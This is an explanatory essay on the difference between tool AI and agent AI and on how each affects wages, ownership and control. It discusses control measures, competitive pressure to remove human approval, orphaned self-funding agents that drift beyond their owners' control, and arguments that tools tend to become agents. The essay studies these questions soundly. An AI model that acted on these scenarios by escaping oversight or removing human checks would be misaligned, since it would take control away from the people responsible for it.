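# AI as Tool or Autonomous Agent, and What Each Means for Human Economic Power

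## Tools, agents and economic power: what the words mean

Some people who write about the economic future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a powerful tool that people direct. Others expect systems that do the work themselves and leave people with little to contribute. An accounting firm, for example, could buy a system that reads a client's invoices, flags the odd ones and suggests how to book them, while an accountant decides what goes into the books. Or it could buy a system that books the invoices, chases missing receipts and files the tax return, alerting an accountant only when something goes wrong. The software might be nearly identical in both cases. The effects on the staff would probably differ, but we can infer less about those effects from the words "tool" and "agent" than it seems.

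### Display or execute

The best-known version of the distinction comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2012. It explains why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He gave Google Maps as a counterexample. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

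Karnofsky then reduced the difference to two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. An agent instead executes A. In the accounting firm, D is the ledger, P might be the client's lawful tax saving, and A is a particular way of filing the return. The tool recommends that way of filing and lists the alternatives, while the agent files the return itself.

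A tool can be as intelligent as an agent, because all the intelligence is in the calculation, which both perform. Programmers can switch a system between the two wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson answered aloud on the show, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each instead.

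One objection was that a system has to gather data before it can score anything, and gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replies that a tool can take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. He adds that people can later let it skip particular steps of human review, once experience has shown that those steps work as intended. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the essay, includes the full reply. The second part of the reply blurs the distinction between tool and agent, because a firm that drops one review step after another can move from a tool to an agent without buying anything new, and nobody could say exactly when the change happened.

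Karnofsky was writing about safety, not wages, and he later relied on the distinction less. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced a broader change of view on AI risk. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. He had not seen AI researchers use the tool argument, and he had come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. The essayist Gwern's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition favours agents in any case. The distinction still holds as a description. In terms of work rather than code, tool AI produces information, advice or finished work at a person's request, and a person decides what to do with it. Agent AI chooses and carries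 out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step.

### Three kinds of autonomy

An agent in this sense can still be completely obedient. Autonomy of execution means carrying out a task set by someone else without step-by-step approval. Autonomy of goals means being able to decide which ends to pursue. Economic independence means earning, contracting or holding resources without a person or firm effectively directing the system. Four examples show how much these differ.

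| System | Execution | Goals | Economic independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No: the driver drives | No: the driver picks the destination | No |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, from pick-up to drop-off | No: the passenger picks the destination and the company writes the rules of service | No: the company owns the car and collects the fare |
| Coding agent that works all day on an assigned task | Yes, within the files and programs it can reach | No: its user chose the task | No: its user or the user's employer pays for the computing |
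| Program that pays for its own computing | Yes | Mostly no: its developer wrote the main objective | In part |

The coding agent is less independent than it looks. In the course of a day it may decide to write the tests first, or to abandon one design for another. These are choices about how to reach a goal set by the user's request, though an observer could easily describe them as choosing goals. If the agent then submits its work as a proposed change, an engineer decides whether to accept it, so the system works as an agent but delivers its results as a tool would.

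The self-funding program is the hard case, and it exists. In February 2026 Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, described Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that must earn enough to keep running. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, defined an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The arithmetic behind the rule is simple. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when

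E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the right side is the costs for that period: running the AI model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The agent covered its costs only if writing and publishing the posts cost less than $200. They found limited evidence that any agent could keep covering its costs for long in realistic conditions.

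Even an agent that could pay its own bills would fall well short of economic independence, because it could still have an owner. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe the usual arrangement for agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets: a person keeps the owner's keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus. Their real-world example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents issue digital tokens to fund themselves. In economic terms, this is a small business with a proprietor and no staff. Qu and colleagues expect most early versions to look like this because developers make money if they share a wallet with the agent or collect a cut whenever its balance passes a threshold, but make none if they give it a fully separate wallet.

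According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), software has no legal status of its own, so an agent needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can use ordinary finance or enter a binding agreement. The paper adds that even a shell company leaves the agent dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) acknowledges that it is still an open question whether lawmakers should ever recognise an AI agent as a person. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent avoid some of these legal barriers, because whoever holds the keys controls the money, regardless of legal status.

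Hu and Fangting are mainly interested in what happens when the owner dies or loses the keys. The agent keeps trading with nobody to monitor or correct it, and its behaviour may eventually drift so far that the original objective no longer describes it. Their paper is speculative design, so this is a scenario and not a finding. Of the agents in this literature, this one comes closest to having all three kinds of autonomy, which it gains because its owner can no longer control it.

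### Three meanings of "tool"

People disagree about whether AI is a tool partly because they use the word for different properties. The historian Yuval Harari told *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", arguing that it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called that statement erroneous. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently cannot do, and that AI should therefore stay under human control and serve human purposes. Both could be right about the same software, because Harari was talking about what the system does, while Margaryan was talking about who directs it and, to some extent, who ought to.

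Karnofsky's two sets of instructions, by contrast, concern how engineers have built the system. A further sense, probably the most important inside a firm, concerns what the developer or employer permits the system to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They sort agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that this role can vary while the model, software and environment stay the same, they give one agent a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, they plan the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, and stops to ask them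 which parts of the literature deserve a closer look.

So the accountants cannot tell from a high test score which kind of system they are about to get. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures.

The same system can be a tool in one sense and an agent in another. Suppose engineers build a coding agent to execute commands. If an employer requires approval before every command, the system is a tool by permission but an agent by construction. If the employer removes that requirement, the system becomes an agent in both senses, but it remains a tool in Margaryan's sense because the employer's purposes still govern it. An orphaned trading program is not a tool in any of these senses. A system could do all of the accountants' work and still fully meet Margaryan's definition, because it would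 serve human purposes, those of the employer, under human direction.

### What economic power consists of

Economic power is the ability to obtain income and to influence what the economy produces. People get it from three sources. The first is work that employers need, which workers are paid for and can withhold. The second is ownership of assets such as land, shares, patents or the computing capacity that runs AI systems ("compute"). The third is control over decisions such as whom to hire, what to build and what the law allows. Managers, directors, officials and voters hold this control in very unequal amounts.

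Many people have one source of economic power without the others. A retired shareholder has ownership but does not work. A night nurse does work that a hospital badly needs, but may own nothing and decide little. A pension fund manager controls other people's money. The person who holds the keys to a self-funding agent has ownership and control but does none of the work. An accountant whose firm gives its bookkeeping to an agent loses the first source, work, and without shares or savings has little left besides a vote.

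Four terms from economics describe how AI shifts income among these people. AI is a complement to a skill if better AI raises the skill's value, and a substitute if better AI lowers it. The labour share is the fraction of total income that pays for human work. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use, and usually comes from scarcity or market power. The example below uses invented figures to apply all four terms to a firm of ten accountants whose only costs are wages and AI.

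| | Before AI | AI advises; clients buy more | AI does the books; clients buy no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Accountants | 10 at $70,000 | 10 at $90,000 | 3 at $60,000 |
| Total wages | $700,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Fee to the AI supplier | none | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Left for the owners | $300,000 | $500,000 | $420,000 |
| Labour share | 70% | 60% | 18% |

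In the middle column, AI is a complement to the accountants' skill, and each earns $20,000 more. The labour share still falls from 70% to 60%, because the owners' and the supplier's income grew faster than wages. A falling labour share therefore does not prove that workers earn less, though it means that a smaller part of the firm's income depends on them. In the right-hand column, AI is a substitute. Seven accountants lose their jobs, and the remaining three take a pay cut because the seven could now replace them.

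Suppose it costs the supplier $100,000 a year, including a normal profit, to provide the bookkeeping system. If it charges $400,000, the other $300,000 is rent, which it can collect only while nobody else offers anything as good. With several rival suppliers, the fee would fall toward $100,000. The savings would go first to the firm's owners and then, if accounting firms also compete, to their clients through lower prices. The seven accountants would get none of the savings unless they were also owners or clients. Rent also arises outside technology companies. If the law let only licensed accountants sign tax returns, and licences were scarce, part of an accountant's salary would be rent.

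### Acting alone and replacing people

The example paired advice with rising wages and independent work with lost jobs, but other combinations are possible. Radiology fits the first pairing. As Narayanan recounts in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), radiologists have adopted AI with enthusiasm and their numbers have grown, partly because demand rises when a task becomes faster and cheaper. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted about a decade ago that they would be all but extinct within five years. A driverless taxi fits the second pairing, because it makes the trip alone and leaves no work for a driver.

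Cash machines break it. A cash machine pays out money with no employee involved, yet Narayanan points out that the machines made it affordable for banks to open more branches, which still needed tellers for everything the machines could not do, and teller employment grew. (It has since fallen in the United States, as customers took to banking by phone.)

Software that only gives advice can also replace people. Route planners have removed most of the market value of knowing a city's streets by heart, a skill that used to protect experienced taxi drivers from newcomers. The same could happen at the accounting firm, where the advisory system in the middle column let each accountant handle 50% more work. If clients had wanted no more bookkeeping than before, seven accountants could have done the work of ten, and three would have left the firm even though a person still approved every entry.

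## The argument that near-term AI will remain a tool

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that people will go on directing AI and earning a living from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that people and institutions largely set, and they think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough.

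They call AI a tool, but they use the word more loosely than Karnofsky did. They argue that a person who had to approve every action would usually end up approving without checking, or lose out to a less safe competitor. Many of the systems they foresee would therefore be agents by Karnofsky's definition, carrying out long tasks with goals and limits chosen by people.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor start from power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than from intelligence, as people who fear superintelligent AI usually do. Humans can now change the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools that their distant ancestors lacked, even though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but they want to keep very capable systems from gaining much power.

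They also doubt that AI will leave people behind, because people use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Chess is an exception because machines win through speed, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. In many tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

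*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that the comparison is defined in a way that guarantees its result, because if the unit is a person plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers, but according to the essay, the human partner had been useless since about 2013. Speed does not explain every human defeat either. People levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

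The objection matters greatly for wages. Suppose an AI system working alone correctly predicts 80 of 100 elections, and a person working with it also predicts 80. The person with AI does as well as the AI alone, so Narayanan and Kapoor's statement still holds, but employers have no reason to pay for the person's forecasts.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that human ability is not fixed. Better data and tools improve human forecasters too, and forecasting does not reward massive computation as chess does. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan describes a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, which he thinks people can win. This is a better answer than the definition because it could be proved wrong, if people lose the race. The race is already close in forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites Forecasting Research Institute figures showing that language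 models have passed the median member of the public and trail the best human forecasters by about 20%, with parity projected for mid-2027. The essay's evidence on persuasion is weaker. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by losing a debate, and the prediction was about persuading them to act against their own interests.

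### From a new model to a changed workplace

A new AI model changes the economy only after companies build products on it, people learn to use them, and organisations restructure. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software, where language models are the method and coding agents are the product. Early adopters began with casual experiments and moved on to more disciplined ways of working. In the last stage, which he calls adaptation, firms might stop buying software and have it made in-house for each team. He thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started.

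His historical model is the electric factory. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, but the distinction between having access to a technology and working differently because of it still matters.

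Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals buy software slowly, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and he cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies face even fewer obstacles to using their own models. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor question such figures. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measure different things, and neither shows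 how often the AI's answer changed a treatment.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that this doesn't make AI normal. Adoption is slow because of institutions, and a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. The stages explain why the effects on workers would be delayed, but they don't guarantee that work will remain.

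Delay alone would not preserve human work, so Narayanan and Kapoor add another step to their argument. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. This has happened many times, but it depends on people being better than machines at picking up new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team that Asterisk published in late 2025. The statement defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply. The signatories agree that such a system would also be better than people at switching to new tasks.

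### Why reliability holds agents back

An AI system can pass a hard test and still do a job poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and Narayanan's talk shows how an accuracy score can hide it. Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets 70% of invoices right. If it always succeeds with the same 70%, say domestic invoices in a standard format, the firm can hand those over and have staff do the rest. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing on any invoice, somebody has to check them all. Accuracy has improved much faster than reliability, so a paper summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026) proposes measuring the two separately.

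Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without human supervision. A general-purpose agent can therefore run unsupervised only where mistakes do little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to close slowly because agents have to learn from real work, where errors can lose money or kill people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what an agent needs to know about a particular firm has also never been written down.

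Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. An AI that learned as much from each hour of experience would not need decades on the road, and he sees no reason to assume that AI will never learn that efficiently. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, similarly suggested to Narayanan that agents may lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and might quickly become reliable once they have them. Narayanan answered that a long wait is the most likely outcome but "not logically required". He would change his mind if a company developed a practical skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in the laboratory.

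### Limits that do not depend on the AI

Even a reliable agent needs limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of them outside the system, using methods from engineering and computer security. For example, an accounting firm could let its agent prepare payments but not release any above $5,000 (restricted permissions), hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it (reversible actions), and stop all payments if the daily total jumps (a circuit breaker). An auditor could also check a random sample of payments every month. These controls don't require the agent to have good values or a person to watch every step.

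Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will pay for such limits because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo had a cautious safety culture and pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also say the market failed in the case of social media, where companies adopted recommendation algorithms with too little attention to safety, partly because harm is harder to trace to an algorithm than to a car crash. A bad hiring decision or a subtly wrong tax strategy seems closer to the social media case.

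Critics doubt that people will keep such limits in place. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to the race between AI companies and to people who already let AI answer their messages without reading them. Whether competition will force firms to remove human checks is an open question. In the joint statement, *AI 2027* adds that outside controls should work on weaker systems but will probably fail on superhuman ones.

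Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), reduces the argument to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people involved and maintain other safeguards, even when capable AI makes it tempting not to. Narayanan does not really dispute the part about choice. He says in his talk that responsible use will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

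### Directing and checking as a job

If AI does more of the work within limits, people have to set those limits, state the task and check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this will make up a growing share of human work. They compare the change to the one in factories, where people once did most of the manual labour and now program robots, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. Describing a task exactly is also harder than it sounds, as people who outsource software development often find.

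Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the job. On that estimate, a 30-day project includes 10 days of coding. If agents code ten times faster, the project still takes 21 days, and even instant coding would only cut it to 20. A tenfold gain in coding speed therefore does not make nine in ten engineers redundant. But this assumes that agents don't shorten the other 20 days, and a company could also hand deciding and testing to agents.

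Narayanan uses radiology to show that jobs can survive an AI that is good at their central task. In 2025 slides for the World Bank, he sets Hinton's failed forecast beside projections that the profession will grow for decades. He says the reason does not seem to be that radiologists do other tasks better than AI, since nobody has identified an ability in which they beat it. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which would lead one to expect such an ability, and Narayanan wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks.

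His 2026 explanation, that cheaper scans increase demand, is incomplete. More scans create work for radiologists only if each scan still needs some of their time. For example, if AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and the number of scans triples, hospitals need 50% more radiologists. Something still keeps a person involved, perhaps the law, liability, patients' trust or a skill that researchers have not yet measured. Until we know which, we cannot infer from radiology how long the work will last. A legal requirement, for instance, protects radiologists only until legislators change it.

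Narayanan also cites translation, saying in the talk that AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. Yet the 2025 essay lists translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both could be true if some translators lost work while others found it, but the example is weaker than he suggests.

### What would prove the view wrong

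The essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat AI, and different evidence would count against each.

The description of near-term AI as a tool would fail if AI systems were already pursuing their own goals beyond anyone's control, or if people had already given them broad authority. Long stretches of independent work would not be enough to refute it, but they do count against part of it. The joint statement of late 2025 said that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and could not work autonomously for long periods. In May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They sharply criticised the report because the "single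 prompt" behind the project ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work nearly autonomously on certain tasks for very long periods.

The prediction has the clearest tests. According to the joint statement, strong AGI in use within a decade would mean that the normal-technology view had failed or was no longer useful. Narayanan gave Cotra some earlier signs to watch for. A general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights, and worked well out of the box in 2025 or 2026, would be "a big shift". Evidence that AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums would substantially change his views. High test scores would not count, since he and Kapoor already expect AI to master most existing benchmarks in the next few years. One of the joint statement's forecasts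 has already failed if mathematics counts as science. The signatories did not expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

The prescription rests partly on values, so observation alone cannot refute it. The case for it would be much weaker if outside controls turned out not to work, or if treating AI as normal left governments unprepared for something worse. The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and that human choices could still lead to a world like *AI 2027*. If firms hand control to AI, a defender can say that the firms ignored the advice, but whether that or a wrong forecast is to blame makes no difference to a worker deciding whether to retrain.

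### Self-improvement and "co-superintelligence"

The argument's biggest change since 2025 is in how it treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. The guide says that external limits would hold even then, and says only in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. Narayanan opened his July 2026 talk with that condition, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future impacts look very different from past ones.

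Narayanan argues that self-improving AI would not necessarily put people out of work overnight. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence as four separate milestones, none of which guarantees another. A company might announce self-improvement when its model had only tuned its successor's settings automatically, or when AI had replaced all the world's AI researchers, and the consequences would be very different. Even a brilliant medical AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Alexander replies that a superintelligence could help remove such bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan's argument is convincing for new drugs but much less so for bookkeeping, where there is no physical or ethical need for such long trials.

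He hopes for "co-superintelligence", in which people keep improving with AI so that together they outperform AI acting alone. He does not think this will happen automatically. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, and warns against using agents as black boxes. He also concedes that people may be unable to keep up in some distant future. Even before then, the advantage would go to those with the time and freedom to learn, and a professor has more of both than most employees.

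### A normal company run by AI

Narayanan seems to think AI could make companies' decisions and still count as normal. In a 2025 conversation with him, Cotra described a world in which people run companies in name only and have to leave the decisions to AI because their competitors do. Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world." He expected it to arrive gradually over decades, and compared it to how no company today could compete without the internet.

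*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a system able to make most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple is nothing like the internet. A commenter replies that a collection of narrow tools, each advising on its own subject, might be able to do this. Narayanan does draw a line in the 2026 talk, where he calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, "already dystopian", whether or not the AI behaves as its makers intended. The line seems to depend on who owns the company and who has the final say, because the AI could make the same decisions either way.

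Suppose the accounting firm is on the permitted side. The partners own it, collect the profits and can switch the AI off. The AI chooses the clients, sets the prices and does the books. The managing partner signs whatever it recommends, since firms that overrule their AI lose business. AI is still a normal technology, and still a tool in the sense that it serves human purposes. But the accountants have no work and the managing partner's job requires only a signature, so the partners' economic power now comes almost entirely from owning the firm.

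Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people will stay in control of AI but wrong that directing and checking it will employ many of them. The number employed depends on how often a person's judgement improves the result and how many people are needed to provide that judgement. They also warn that human control could become a rubber stamp, as it would if a managing partner never dared to disagree with the AI.

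## The argument that tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will tend to remove people who approve whatever an AI recommends. A managing partner in this role still draws a salary, and clients still wait for the signature. Branwen argues that an agent is faster and cheaper because no one has to approve each action, and that the freedom to act also makes it better at answering questions. If he is right about both, a firm that keeps its AI as a tool will get slower work and worse advice.

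### The slowest step

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science that generalises the arithmetic of Narayanan's 30-day software project. If one part of a process takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose an accounting firm takes ten minutes to decide on a payment, with five for the AI's analysis and five for a person's approval. Here p is 0.5. An AI that works ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half minutes, which makes the process about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of the process, because approval would still take five minutes.

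Dropping the human approval step becomes more tempting as the AI improves. At first, this would have cut the time from ten minutes to five. With the faster AI, it would cut the time from five and a half minutes to half a minute, an elevenfold gain. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually prefer an AI that is worse than a person in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper. He points to high-frequency trading, where no firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Such speed also carries risks. At Knight Capital, a trading firm, losses mounted before staff could work out what had gone wrong.

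Amdahl's law limits how quickly a firm can make one decision, but not how many it can make in a day, because the accounting firm could hire more approvers or have one person approve payments in batches. Human approval is therefore a severe handicap when an opportunity disappears within seconds, but only an added expense when work can wait. But if the AI's analysis once cost $5 and now costs almost nothing, a $5 approval is nearly the whole cost of the decision, and a rival that skips it can charge far less.

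*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

### Acting as a way of learning

Gwern's second argument would apply even to a firm in no hurry. Before an AI system gives an answer, someone or something must decide which parts of the input it focuses on, how long it computes, which examples it learns from and which experiment to run next. Gwern argues that a system that learns to make these choices will outperform one whose designers fixed them in advance.

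For example, suppose a bank reviews payments above a certain limit, between $0 and $1,000, and a system has to find that limit. If it learns from a random sample of past payments, it needs roughly 1,000 to find the limit to within a dollar. If it can choose its own test payments, it can try $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the result, and find the limit in about ten tries. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, where the number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). He also cites AlphaGo, which reached professional level at the board game Go by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

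Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can do anything the best tool can, and sometimes more. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. He says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and enough time for its experiments to pay off. Both conditions are hard to meet in business, since an accounting agent that experiments will file some tax returns wrongly. The proof also compares the two systems at their best, but an employer has to consider how badly each might fail.

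The first argument matters more for workers, because the second is more about how engineers will build AI than about who will have a job. A system can choose its own training examples and still only give advice. Chess players, for instance, analyse their games with programs that learned by playing against themselves. Similarly, a system can be allowed to query a database without being allowed to pay an invoice.

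Gwern applies his argument even to Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic and therefore the data it receives. He assumes that Google also tests variations on its users to increase use of the service. He suggests that the whole system has become a "secret agent", with drivers carrying out the actions.

Stuart Armstrong describes another route in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The tool is also one of their resources, and may be the most capable one. For many goals, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

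One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would not create an agent that keeps going. Another answered that telling it to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. The discussion did not settle how far the argument extends beyond toy cases, but an everyday version seems likely. If the accounting partners ask how to make bookkeeping cheaper, "let the system book invoices without approval" may be the correct answer. They can refuse, but their competitors will probably get the same advice.

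### What happened to the chess teams

In 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what Kasparov called "Advanced Chess", in which each player had a computer beside him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Writing in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010, Kasparov attributed the draw to the machines, which had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but his explanation is relevant to wages because it describes a tool that helped both players and made his particular skill worth less.

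In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament in which people and computers could team up in any combination. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, far below those of the grandmasters they defeated. Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

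Even then, the teams' advantage over computers alone was uncertain. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

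In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern says human-computer teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. He thinks the human players became a liability in chess around 2007, when teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how this changed. In a 2017 event he beat the reigning Russian champion with an opening idea he had found himself and checked by computer. He later won the championship final with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn, and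 still drew. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

The order of events fits Gwern's economic argument, since people remained useful longest where slowness was the smallest disadvantage. But chess lacks much of what keeps people involved in other work. The result of a game is unambiguous, a loss harms nobody else, and no client asks who is responsible. When a reader objected that such games cannot stand for all human activity, Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have generalised from chess when they liked the conclusion. That criticism of them is fair, but it doesn't make chess a better guide to other work, such as accounting.

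### When a human check pays for itself

Outside chess, the value of a person in the loop depends on what mistakes cost. Let e be the chance that the AI makes a serious error, q the share of such errors that a person catches, L the firm's loss from an error, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. The check pays for itself if

e × q × L > c.

The figures below are invented.

| | Routine invoice | Complex tax return | Same return, better AI | Same return, client bears 90% of the loss |
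|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Firm's loss per error | $50 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected saving from a check | $0.40 | $800 | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of a check | $2 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes | No | No |

The third column supports Gwern's argument, because a better AI makes the check not worth its cost, even though an error is as costly as before. The last column shows why liability matters. The AI is no better than in the second column, and a $200 check would still prevent $800 of expected harm, but the firm drops it because its client would suffer most of that harm. If a court made the firm pay the full loss, the firm would restore the check.

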